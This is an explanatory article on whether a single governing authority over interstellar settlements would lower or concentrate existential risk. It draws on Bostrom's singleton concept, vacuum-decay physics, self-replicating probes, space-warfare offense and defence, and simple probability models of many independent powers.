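# Would a single authority over cosmic resources reduce existential risk or concentrate it?

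## What a single authority over space would be

Humanity or its successors may one day settle other star systems. If they settled ten thousand, all of the settlements could live under one government with the power to stop any of them from building a weapon or running an experiment that endangered the rest. Alternatively, each settlement could have its own government, free to do as it liked with its own star. Writers on the long-term future disagree about which would be safer. A single government could prevent a careless or malicious settlement from causing a disaster for everyone. But the whole future would then depend on that government's values and judgment, and nobody outside it would be strong enough to correct its mistakes.

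### Bostrom's singleton

The main term in this debate is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A single authority over space is a singleton whose domain includes the settlement and resources of other star systems. Its opposite is a multipolar future with multiple independent powers, meaning actors that no other actor can stop from using their resources as they choose.

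Whether an authority counts as a singleton depends partly on who else is within reach. Bostrom points out that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach of Earth. But many singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

The agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a set of values, if all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same ones. Bostrom even allows for a self-enforcing moral code that requires followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can detect those who don't, the holdouts do better by joining. He counts this as a singleton only if the code prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole society. A singleton can also allow diversity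 and interfere little. A machine might only guarantee security in the background, while inhabitants pursue whatever they like and hardly notice it. At the other extreme, LessWrong's reference entry *Singleton* notes that a singleton might destroy the civilisation on coming to power.

Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems, in which every party does worse because none can rely on the others to hold back. Arms races are the clearest example, and they are costly even when no war follows. Another is a race to colonise space, in which rivals might burn up resources that everyone could have used, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts. A singleton set up early enough could also stop one state or clique from using a technological lead to take everything. And it could restrain evolutionary competition where that favoured creatures or ways of life that nobody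 would want.

The main argument against a singleton is that its failures would be harder to correct. If a state today adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors overtake it, some of its people leave, foreign technology comes in, and reformers can point to the neighbours' prosperity. Other states may invade. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Bostrom suggests that a good one might reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies inside itself, although that variety would last only as long as the singleton tolerated it. He also lists two other drawbacks, extra bureaucracy and the danger of war if one group tried to impose a singleton on powerful opponents.

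He thinks it "more likely true than not" that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, partly because political organization has grown in scale over history, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence might carry the trend further, though cryptography could work against it. Once formed, a singleton might be perpetually stable. Later writers discuss this possibility as lock-in, the point after which some important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change.

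The historical trend is weaker evidence for space than for Earth, because it took place on one planet while communication was getting faster, and interstellar settlement would make communication slower. If the trend supports anything here, it supports a singleton that forms before expansion and then tries to keep control. Bostrom's remark that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems is close to true by definition, since an agency that can defeat every rival and control its whole domain can presumably make its members cooperate. It is much harder to establish whether anything people could actually build across light-years would have that ability.

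### Four conditions that the word covers

Because the definition is so broad, people who argue about a single authority may have any of four different conditions in mind:

- one actor rules;
- many actors share one value system;
- many actors obey one enforced constitution;
- no actor outside the home system is powerful.

A future can meet one of these and fail the others. A good test is what happens when one settlement starts to behave differently from the rest.

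Identical machines, one at every star, all running the same program and answering to nobody, would share one value system. The EA Forum entry on the singleton requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent, so the machines would qualify as long as they acted alike. But no machine would have authority over any other, so if damage or a local accident changed one machine's goals, nothing in this arrangement would stop it. The designers could program the other machines to intervene, but that would add a system of enforcement to the arrangement.

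A federation with a common police force can enforce its rules, which the machines cannot, and its members don't need to agree as the machines do. They might differ in religion, law and purpose, provided that the police could stop any of them from doing a short list of forbidden things. Whether one actor also rules depends on who controls the police and who could defeat them. If the members direct the police jointly and no member or group could defeat them, the federation is a singleton much like the liberal democratic state that Bostrom uses as a comparison. If the police can ignore the members, the police are the ruler. If a third of the members could overpower the police, the federation is not a singleton, and its constitution holds only until that third falls out with the rest.

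A single actor could rule without shared values or a constitution. A dictator with a garrison at every star could govern thousands of populations that hated the regime and one another. The dictator could prevent any settlement from endangering the others, but nobody could restrain the dictator.

Unlike the other conditions, the condition that no actor outside the home system is powerful restricts where power lies but not how many actors hold it. The forum writer JordanStone (2025) argued in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that independent settlements would eventually cause a catastrophe that no part of the galaxy survived. A sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, considers sending out only machinery that harvests energy and materials, so that no independent power beyond the home system could start such a catastrophe. Yet that future could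 still be multipolar, with its conflicts confined to the home system, because a hundred rival states around the Sun could each own mines at other stars. The outposts also probably would not stay powerless, since equipment that can manage a star's output for centuries, when its owners' instructions take years to arrive, already has much of what makes an actor dangerous.

The sequel also helps explain why the differences matter. It traces galaxy-wide catastrophe to actors that are powerful, divergent and abundant, and argues that removing any one of these features would reduce the threat. Shared values reduce divergence, and keeping outposts empty limits the number of actors. An enforced constitution can limit power, for instance by capping the resources any settlement may own. A single ruler could use any of these methods, or none of them.

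### Distance and independence

The Milky Way probably contains 100 to 400 billion stars and measures about 100,000 light-years across, according to NASA's *Our Milky Way Galaxy*. Ten thousand systems would be at most one star in ten million. The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away, so a reply to a message sent there would take at least eight and a half years to arrive. A message between distant parts of the galaxy would take tens of thousands of years one way. A signal to Mars takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes, and a writer in The Space Review thinks even that delay is enough to change how command works.

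Ships are slower than signals. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) note in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* that existing probes such as Voyager 2 would need about 100,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest stars, though they see no physical barrier to much faster craft. If a settlement fifty light-years away rebelled, the ruler at home would learn of it fifty years later, and a fleet sent at once would arrive more than a century after the rebellion began.

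For this reason many writers expect settlements to drift into independence. JordanStone treats them as independent actors because of the distance between them. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015), an essay on what starflight might do for human thought, says that one might expect any attempt at interstellar political union to be hopeless, then asks whether it is and whether anarchy must follow. Nautilus' *Why colonizing the galaxy is the highest good* presents the same distances as reassuring, since a unified tyranny would be hard to maintain across them. But they would also make it hard to stop a remote settlement from doing something terrible.

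An argument from the search for alien life makes lasting unity look even less likely. Wright and colleagues describe a "monocultural fallacy" in popular explanations of why nobody has met aliens. These explanations assign one habit to aliens in general, such as preferring to stay at home, but they work only if every species has that habit. By the same reasoning, a single authority lasts only if none of the ten thousand settlements ever breaks away successfully, while a multipolar future requires only a few to do so.

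Communication delays do not rule out a single authority, however. *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (2012), on the novelist Olaf Stapledon's idea of a commonwealth of worlds, suggests that interstellar communities may still be possible if their cultures last for hundreds of thousands or millions of years. A thousand-year exchange of letters would take up a small part of that time. Distance makes command from a centre unworkable, but an authority could instead place agents in every system before or along with the settlers, so that enforcement would always be local. JordanStone mentions superintelligent systems that act independently but in coordination for this purpose. Distance would then undermine the authority's control only if the agents drifted from their purpose, rebelled or lost to the people they supervised.

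According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), if a civilisation spreads between galaxies at more than about 26 per cent of the speed of light, most of the volume it finally occupies can never send a signal home, because the expansion of the universe carries those regions out of contact. A home government could send its values or its police with the ships, but it would never learn what happened to them in those regions.

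### Existential risk and s-risk

An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of the good that the future could hold. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why defining it by extinction alone would be too narrow. An oppressive regime might take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Humanity would survive, but those who study existential risk would still regard the outcome as comparable to extinction.

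A future can be an existential catastrophe even without cruelty. Suppose each of the ten thousand systems could support ten billion people with good lives, but an authority permanently restricts people to one system and uses the other 9,999 for monuments that no one will ever visit. Nobody dies early and the civilisation lasts as long as the stars do, but 99.99 per cent of the possible good lives are never lived.

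That verdict assumes that lives which never begin count as a loss. Not everyone accepts this, and Greaves notes that how bad extinction is also depends on similar disputes in population ethics. The objection applies less to the oppressive regime, because its victims exist. Greaves also points out that people living shortly after a takeover could not be certain it was permanent, so they could not know whether the catastrophe had already happened or they were in a bad century. One remedy is to define the catastrophe as a loss of expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability.

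An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) uses a numerical example to distinguish it from existential risk. In a future with 10<sup>35</sup> happy individuals, some event adds 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones, or one for every ten billion happy ones. This is not an existential catastrophe, because most of the good survives, but the total suffering is greater than anything in history. Painless extinction would be an existential catastrophe without astronomical suffering. A single authority might therefore protect a civilisation very well against one kind of disaster and badly against the other.

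Whether a single authority would make the future safer thus depends on which risks it would remove, leave in place and create. It would chiefly remove the risk of disasters that one settlement could inflict on the others and of races that no competitor dares to leave. It would leave in place risks such as an attack by stronger aliens or a physical catastrophe that nobody sets off. The new risks would be errors that reach every system at once, the loss of rivals who might have corrected them, and the struggle to become the authority in the first place. The risks in each group depend on the kind of authority. Identical machines offer no protection against a copy that goes wrong, and a federal police that enforces only a ban on weapons would have no reason to interfere with a settlement that tortured its own inhabitants.

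## Catastrophes that could spread through a whole galaxy

The safety argument for a single authority assumes that one settlement among ten thousand could destroy all the others. If that were impossible, spreading out would be a good defence by itself. An accident or an attack would wipe out the settlements around a few stars, and survivors elsewhere could resettle them.

### Which threats have no size limit

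JordanStone sorted threats by how far they reach. Volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and nuclear war can ruin a planet, so a civilisation survives them by living in many places. Other threats cross space but have a limited range. A supernova may harm a few neighbouring systems, a failed attempt to re-engineer a star may ruin one system, and an outburst from the galaxy's central black hole may strip the atmospheres from planets across the inner galaxy. A civilisation can survive these too by spreading further, although that takes longer.

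Growth gives no such protection against a threat that copies itself or has no limit to its range. JordanStone listed ten candidates and guessed, for each, how likely it is to be real and how likely it would be to end a galactic civilisation once it started. The last column multiplies the two guesses:

| Threat | Chance that it is real | Chance that it would be fatal | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
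| Superintelligent AI | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| War with aliens | 75% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Contact with other universes | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Collapse of society or loss of value | 10% | 100% | 10% |
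| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |

Alien attack, collision with another universe and societal collapse do not bear on the premise, because no single settlement would inflict them on the rest. If the other seven catastrophes were independent of one another, JordanStone's figures would imply a 98 per cent chance that at least one is both real and fatal. Without self-replicating machines and superintelligence, the chance falls to 68 per cent. Without vacuum decay as well, it falls to 35 per cent, and more than half of that comes from entries that JordanStone gave a default value of 10 per cent because the physics is so speculative. The premise therefore depends mainly on vacuum decay and on whether an attacker could beat a prepared defender.

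JordanStone also assumes that the list contains fewer than half of the real threats. The evidence is a catalogue of 100 cosmic dangers to Earth, arranged by decade of discovery. Discoveries seem to have peaked, though a burst of new science could change that. But a catalogue of dangers to one planet is weak evidence of how many dangers could cross a galaxy. In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, JordanStone puts the probability that such threats are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day".

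### How vacuum decay would work

In physics, the vacuum is the lowest-energy state of the quantum fields that fill all of space, and particles are disturbances in those fields. One of the fields, the Higgs field, gives other particles their mass. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares its present value to a boulder at the bottom of a valley, which rolls back if pushed a little way up the side. Since the 1970s, physicists have speculated that a deeper valley lies farther out. If it does, the present state is a "false", or metastable, vacuum, which survives small disturbances but is not the lowest-energy state.

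The hill between the valleys is an energy barrier. A quantum fluctuation can occasionally carry a tiny region of space through it, but the region usually shrinks back at once, because the wall between the two states takes energy to make. In the simplest version of the calculation, the wall of a bubble of radius r requires energy 4πr²σ, where σ is the wall's energy per unit area. The change of state inside the bubble releases (4/3)πr³ε, where ε is the energy released per unit volume. Above a critical radius of 2σ/ε, further growth releases more energy than the extra wall requires, so the bubble expands instead of vanishing. *Destroying the universe* (2026), an essay on whether anyone could set off this process deliberately, compares it to a fizzy drink, in which gas bubbles must also reach a critical size before they grow.

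Past that size, the released energy would drive the wall outward at nearly the speed of light, so any radiation from the bubble would arrive only just ahead of it. Atoms could not survive the change in the laws of physics inside. The essay quotes a 1980 calculation by Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia in which the interior then collapses under its own gravity, so nothing new could live there either. If a settlement at one edge of the Milky Way started a bubble, settlements at the far edge would have about 100,000 years left, but they could not learn of the bubble until just before it reached them.

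Bubbles of vacuum decay should also form spontaneously, but very rarely. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports a calculation that brought the expected date forward by a factor of 10,000 but still left it extremely remote. The danger that matters for settlements is that somebody might trigger the decay.

### Whether anyone could trigger it

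*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 105 physicists with relevant expertise, 20 of whom answered. On average, they put the probability that our vacuum is metastable at 45.6 per cent, but their answers fell into three groups. Seven respondents gave 70 to 95 per cent, because the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, predicts a metastable Higgs field when physicists put in the measured values. Another seven gave 10 per cent or less, mostly because they expect the Standard Model to fail at the enormous energies involved. The remaining six answered 50 per cent, and many of them meant that nobody can know.

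The survey then asked how likely it is, assuming the vacuum is metastable, that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay. Eleven of the 20 respondents answered zero, five answered 90 per cent or more, one answered 10 per cent and another answered 50. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8 per cent, which cannot be right, because those seven non-zero answers add up to at least 510, making the average over 20 people at least 25.5 per cent. The published standard deviation of 42 points is also too large for 20 answers between 0 and 100 with an average of 18.8. Even a correct average would be a poor summary, because most answers were either zero or at least 90 per cent.

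The most common reason for answering zero was that decay would already have happened if anything could trigger it. The early universe was extremely hot, and 13.7 billion years of natural events have presumably reproduced the conditions of every experiment anyone could perform. Three respondents thought the energy required was too high or that quantum field theory ruled out triggering decay, and two thought an experiment would have only local effects. Those who answered 90 per cent or more reasoned that a sufficiently advanced and motivated civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. They suggested particle accelerators as large as the Sun, or artificial black holes.

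Neither the universe's survival so far nor the lack of a physical law against destabilising the Higgs field settles whether anyone could do it. Heat in the early universe supplied energy for bubbles but also stabilised the Higgs field, as King's College London's *The Higgs particle could have ended the universe by now* explains, so surviving that period is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Natural collisions are a better test, but only of some methods. According to *Destroying the universe*, cosmic rays have probably collided in pairs at energies close to those at which the Higgs field becomes unstable, but large numbers of particles at such energies have never met in a carefully arranged pattern. Being allowed by the laws of physics also doesn't make something achievable. For example, a black hole of 10<sup>100</sup> kilograms would break no law of physics, but nobody could make one,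 because the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms of matter.

The sample also has a selection problem. Some physicists refused to take part because they feared that journalists would use the results to suggest that present-day colliders are dangerous. Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear made some respondents lower their estimates, perhaps unconsciously. (They say the survey has no bearing on the safety of existing or planned machines.) Physicists who find the question silly may also have ignored the invitation, which would raise the average. With 85 answers missing, nobody can say which effect is larger.

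*Destroying the universe* bases its estimates on physics instead. It estimates about a 90 per cent chance that we live in a false vacuum and about a 25 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger its decay. The 25 per cent figure combines two ways of triggering the decay.

A civilisation might be able to trigger vacuum decay through the Higgs field. The author gives a 90 per cent chance that the true particle masses imply a metastable vacuum and an 80 per cent chance that the Standard Model's prediction holds at high energies, or about 70 per cent for both. The author then gives a 10 per cent chance that a civilisation could trigger the decay by assembling the right configuration of Higgs particles. Small black holes are another possible trigger, with a 20 per cent chance that they would work and a 30 per cent chance that anyone could make them, or 6 per cent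 for both. The Higgs route therefore has a probability of 70% × (10% + 6%), or about 11 per cent, which the author rounds to 10.

The other route depends on whatever theory of quantum gravity replaces the Standard Model at still higher energies. Many such theories, including string theory, seem to allow many different vacua, and it would be a coincidence if ours had the lowest energy. The author estimates an 80 per cent chance that our vacuum is metastable in this way and a 20 per cent chance of triggering its decay if so, which gives 16 per cent. The chance that at least one route works is then 1 − (0.90 × 0.84), or about 24 per cent.

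Triggering vacuum decay through the Higgs field would take little total energy, but the particles would have to be arranged very precisely. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that about a thousand overlapping Higgs particles would be enough, with a total energy of less than a kilojoule, or under a quarter of a dietary calorie. But each particle would need roughly a hundred thousand times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator yet built, and all of them would have to converge as one spherical wave. Smashing a few particles together almost never produces a thousand Higgs particles at once, because the probability falls exponentially with the number required. Hotter and bigger collisions produce disordered particles instead of the required wave. Strumia also considers making the Higgs particles from beams of muons, heavier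 relatives of the electron. The accelerator might be 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon, and the muons would have to start in a correlated quantum state that Strumia calls "completely fantastical".

Physicists disagree about whether a small black hole might help a bubble of vacuum decay to form, much as a scratch inside a glass helps fizz to form. Rajantie (2023), in *Higgs Vacuum Metastability*, describes some calculations in which the smallest black holes trigger decay before they evaporate, and others in which the heat of their own radiation stabilises the field. In *Black holes don't source fast Higgs vacuum decay* (2023), Strumia argues that the effect is negligible. *Destroying the universe* gives the sceptics an 80 per cent chance of being right. Making the black holes would also be hard, because with existing methods an accelerator for the necessary particles would be nearly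 as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

The essay's and the survey's estimates are closer than their headline figures suggest. Dividing the essay's 25 per cent by its 90 per cent for a false vacuum gives about a 28 per cent chance of triggering decay in a metastable universe, and the corrected survey average is at least 25.5 per cent. The estimates differ mainly on how likely the vacuum is to be metastable. JordanStone's 50 per cent is close to the survey's average for metastability alone, so it implies almost no chance that decay is possible but nobody can cause it. The essay's total is also fragile, because the last step in the larger of its two routes is a 20 per cent estimate that the author offers only "if forced to guess".

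Both estimates also concern what an advanced civilisation could do, whereas the premise concerns one settlement. If triggering decay takes the resources of a galaxy, a settlement with a single star cannot do it. According to the essay, a trigger is very unlikely with the resources of the solar system, at least in the near term. A rogue settlement could plausibly cause vacuum decay only if some undiscovered method required few resources, or if the settlement could gather the output of many stars without anyone stopping it.

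### Which settled galaxies would survive

Even vacuum decay might not destroy everything if a civilisation had spread far beyond the Milky Way. *Destroying the universe* models settlers who spread from galaxy to galaxy, where each newly settled galaxy has some chance of starting a decay bubble. Cosmic expansion limits how far light leaving home today can ever travel, and the model sets that distance to 1.

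Suppose that settlers travel at the speed of light and that any bubble starts as soon as they arrive. With distances measured as fractions of the reachable radius, a bubble that starts at distance d from home can spread only a further 1 − d before cosmic expansion carries everything else out of reach. A galaxy is lost if the distance from home to the trigger plus the distance from the trigger to the galaxy is less than 1. Triggers that meet this condition lie inside an ellipsoid with home at one focus and the galaxy at the other. For a galaxy at distance r from home, the ellipsoid fills (1 − r²)/8 of the reachable volume. If N triggers are expected in total, scattered at random, the galaxy survives with probability e<sup>−N(1 − r²)/8</sup>.

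With a hundred expected triggers, the home galaxy has about four chances in a million of surviving, while a galaxy at the edge is almost certain to survive. Averaged over all settled galaxies, about 11 per cent survive with a hundred expected triggers and about 1.2 per cent with a thousand. The surviving share is roughly inversely proportional to the expected number of triggers. It falls much more slowly than exponentially because a bubble that starts behind the frontier moves no faster than the frontier and cannot catch it.

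Real ships would be slower than light, which gives the bubbles an advantage. But settlers might need time to learn how to trigger decay, and the longer they take, the less far each bubble can reach. The frontier stays ahead only if its speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, exceeds e<sup>−τ/T</sup>, where τ is the delay and T is the Hubble time, a measure of how quickly the universe expands. If T is 14 billion years and the delay is a million years, the settlers must average more than 99.99 per cent of the speed of light. With a delay of a billion years, 93 per cent would be enough. Below the threshold, the bubbles overtake the frontier, and survival falls exponentially as the number of triggers grows.

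Only a civilisation that expanded at extreme speed could expect to save much of itself from vacuum decay. Cosmic expansion would not protect settlements inside the Milky Way, because gravity holds the galaxy together. A single bubble of decay would eventually reach all ten thousand of them.

### Self-replicating weapons and other threats that spread

A self-replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe, would travel to a star, build copies of itself from local material and send them to other stars. If every probe made one copy before both moved on, 14 doublings would produce enough probes for ten thousand systems, and fewer than 40 would produce enough for every star in the Milky Way. The novelist Charlie Stross, whom JordanStone quotes, imagined probes that build lasers powered by a star's entire output and fire them at any planet that shows signs of technology. Such a machine seems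 to require no new physics, which is why JordanStone puts its reality at 100 per cent.

Probes that spread can still be stopped. Stross's scenario works best against young civilisations that have no defences. An advanced settlement could watch for a probe and destroy it before it had built anything dangerous. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* accepts that such probes may be easy to defend against unless somebody releases them into uninhabited space and they have time to multiply. This exception is serious because even ten thousand settlements would leave almost all of the galaxy's stars unwatched, and a probe could build an arsenal at any of them. Defence against replicators therefore depends on monitoring empty systems as well as settled ones.

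Strange matter is a hypothetical form of matter, made partly of particles called strange quarks, that might be more stable than ordinary atoms. If so, a small droplet might convert whatever it touched, and the process might throw out more droplets that carried the conversion to other stars. But unlike a vacuum bubble, a droplet must hit other matter to spread, and most of space is empty. JordanStone thinks an advanced civilisation could probably contain the problem, perhaps by repelling the droplets with gravitational waves or particle beams. It is also somewhat reassuring that collisions between neutron stars, which might release such droplets, have been happening for billions of years in galaxies that still contain ordinary stars.

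A dangerous idea could spread faster than any droplet because it would travel by radio or laser. JordanStone uses the term "memetic hazards" for information that topples whole civilisations or persuades them to abandon their moral goals. The probability of such a hazard is hard to estimate because there is no known example on this scale, and JordanStone concedes that nobody may ever be able to prove that such ideas don't exist. But an idea needs a receptive audience, so one that ruined one society might mean nothing to another with different minds or a different language. A settlement could also stop listening. Settlements that never communicated would be safe unless they arrived at the same idea independently.

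A hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human and bent on destruction, differs from the other threats because it would need one of them as a weapon. JordanStone argues that even a friendly superintelligence elsewhere in the galaxy could not stop it, because destroying is easier than protecting. A reader replied that any interstellar civilisation would probably already have its own superintelligence, and that mature civilisations would know much the same physics, so a newcomer would have no technological advantage outside the territory it held. If so, a hostile superintelligence at one settlement would be roughly as dangerous as the best weapon any settlement could build, and counting it separately from vacuum decay and self-replicating machines would count the same danger twice.

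### Attack and defence between stars

JordanStone originally argued that attackers would have the advantage over defenders. Nuclear weapons, for example, could destroy within an hour any country that took centuries to build. JordanStone expects that, with enough resources and time, somebody will always find a weapon that overcomes the existing defences. A self-replicating probe could study a settlement's defences and redesign itself to defeat them. JordanStone acknowledged that this was a minority view among the people consulted.

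One critic replied that distance favours the defender. To destroy something far away, an attacker must concentrate a great deal of energy on a very small area, using a narrow beam or a fast projectile. The defender can make the attacker miss by moving unpredictably.

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, analyses this question, and Rob Wiblin (2026), of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presented the analysis to a wider audience. It describes a hypothetical war between two neighbouring galaxies, each using the energy of all its stars. If the attacker could combine its galaxy's output into one laser, the beam could deliver 10<sup>35</sup> watts and blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, without warning. But the attacker would be aiming with information 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years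 to arrive. The attacker could still predict the positions of stars and planets, but not those of small habitats that changed course at random.

Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they are slower than light, so a defender who saw the launch would have some warning. A projectile travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light would give a defender in a neighbouring galaxy up to about 250,000 years of warning. The defender could then use lasers to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, which takes far fewer resources than launching it did. Invasion fleets are at an even greater disadvantage because they have to slow down. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge, who points out that the ships must carry their own braking fuel, which the attacker must spend more energy accelerating. Their exhaust would also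 reveal them for thousands of years before they arrived.

This analysis does not apply directly to settlements within one galaxy. A projectile crossing the 4.25 light-years to Proxima Centauri at 90 per cent of the speed of light would arrive less than six months after the light from its launch. At 99 per cent, the warning would be about two weeks. This is closer to the essay *Colder War*, where solar systems notice fast vessels only when it is too late. Lasers are also much easier to build for this range. An attacker in a neighbouring galaxy would need a mirror, or an array acting as one, several million kilometres across to focus near-infrared light on an Earth-sized target, while an attacker at Proxima Centauri would need one only several kilometres across.

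Evasion still works at that distance, though. An attacker would be relying on information 4.25 years old, and the beam would take another 4.25 years to arrive. Over those 8.5 years, a habitat accelerating steadily at one ten-millionth of Earth's gravity would end up more than 30 million kilometres from where the attacker expected it. A planet can't dodge this way. Between nearby stars, then, scattered, mobile habitats would be hard to destroy, but a settlement with most of its people on one planet would be an easy target.

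Scattered habitats are safer, but they gather a star's energy less efficiently than collectors packed around it, which are also harder to move. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a critical review of Millidge's essay, disputes some of the physics and finds errors in several steps, but accepts that the main conclusion may still hold. One error is Millidge's suggestion of sheltering habitats behind a giant black hole, whose gravity would focus the attacker's light.

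JordanStone has since moved towards the view that defenders have the advantage. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* predicts that basic physics will settle the question in favour of defence, though by an uncertain margin. A defensive advantage would protect settlements from bombardment and conquest but not from vacuum decay, since whoever started a bubble would not need to aim it or get it past anyone's defences.

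## How risk changes with the number of independent powers

Extra settlements protect a civilisation against disasters that stay where they start. But they raise the risk of disasters that one settlement could inflict on all the others, because each new independent power is one more that might cause them. The case for a single authority depends partly on which effect is larger, and basic probability theory is enough to compare them.

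### Spreading out as protection

Suppose each of N settlements has a probability p of dying out in a given century, independently of the others. The chance that all of them die out in the same century is then p<sup>N</sup>. If p is 10 per cent, a civilisation with one settlement has a 10 per cent chance of dying out each century. With two settlements the chance is 1 per cent, and with six it is one in a million. These figures assume that survivors resettle the dead places before the next century begins.

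The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on JordanStone's essay about interstellar travel, noted that the number of settlements only has to grow with the logarithm of time for the civilisation to have some chance of lasting for ever. For example, it could keep two settlements for its first nine centuries, four for the next ninety centuries, six for the next nine hundred, and so on. The combined risk would be about 9 per cent in the first period, about 0.9 per cent in the second and about 0.09 per cent in the third. However long the series continues, the risks add up to about 10 per cent, so the civilisation has about a 90 per cent chance of never dying out.

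In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019) defends space settlement as a means of survival. Christopher Lankhof's essay *Security Among The Stars* is more guarded, arguing that settlements add security only if each can survive without supplies from the others and a catastrophe in one does not trigger others elsewhere.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that settlement would help soon enough. Many people who think existential risk is high today expect it to fall to a low level within a few centuries, a view known as the time of perils hypothesis. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad starts from a model in which every century has the same value and the same risk r of being the last. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)/r centuries, which is four centuries if r is 20 per cent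 and 999 if r is 0.1 per cent. A long future is therefore likely only if risk falls a long way and does so early, since at 20 per cent per century the chance of surviving fifty centuries is about one in 70,000.

Space settlement would reduce natural risks, but Thorstad points out that these are a tiny part of the total. Ord puts natural existential risk over the next century at one in ten thousand and total existential risk at one in six, so eliminating every natural risk would remove about 0.06 per cent of the total. Much of the rest comes from engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that something able to kill everyone on Earth would fail to reach a few colonists on Mars. He grants that a civilisation spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a spreading catastrophe, but thinks this protection is many millennia away. He leaves aside the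 idea that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity that could manage the risks.

Matthew Rendall (2024) replied in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that some settlements would probably isolate themselves. People might leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and then refuse all contact. A hostile AI or computer virus that travels as a signal can only spread to a settlement that receives it. The settlements' controls on contact would be imperfect, but only a minority would have to succeed for humanity to survive. If ten settlements each had a 10 per cent chance of isolating themselves, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65 per cent.

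One commenter objected that a killer probe needs no receiver and is easier to send than a colony. Rendall answered that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that distance would probably favour the defenders. He conceded that isolation may not help against vacuum decay.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. Thorstad's doubts concern the next few centuries, which a civilisation with ten thousand star systems would already have survived. Natural disasters and local collapses would hardly threaten such a civilisation, but disasters that people cause and that spread still could.

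### When any one power can destroy the rest

Now let p be the chance that one independent power starts a galaxy-wide catastrophe in a given century. The chance that it does not is 1 − p, and the chance that none of N powers does is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The chance that at least one does is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

With a thousand powers and p = 0.001, the chance that none of them starts a catastrophe in a given century is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63 per cent. Multiplying 1,000 by 0.001 would give 100 per cent, but that counts centuries in which two or more powers would start one more than once. JordanStone describes the probability as rising in proportion to the number of actors. This is accurate while N × p is well below one, but beyond that the probability rises more slowly towards 100 per cent.

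| Chance per power per century | 1,000 powers | 10,000 powers | 1 million powers | 100 billion powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 63% | over 99.99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000001% | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 9.5% |

The formula can easily mislead if p includes doubt about whether the catastrophe is physically possible. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it is impossible, and that otherwise each power has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing it each century. The average chance per power is one in two thousand, so the formula gives 99.3 per cent for ten thousand powers. The right answer is about 50 per cent, because if the catastrophe is physically impossible, no power can cause it. Similarly, *Destroying the universe* gives a 25 per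 cent chance for triggering vacuum decay, so the risk from that source cannot exceed 25 per cent, however many powers there are.

Lukas Finnveden, who replied to JordanStone on the EA Forum, doubts that independent powers would doom the future, even if they didn't coordinate. He thinks, for instance, that an advanced civilisation could probably stop self-replicating machines. If so, p for that threat is close to zero and adding powers does little harm. He also expects people to find solutions before they settle the stars, because settlement is slow and difficult.

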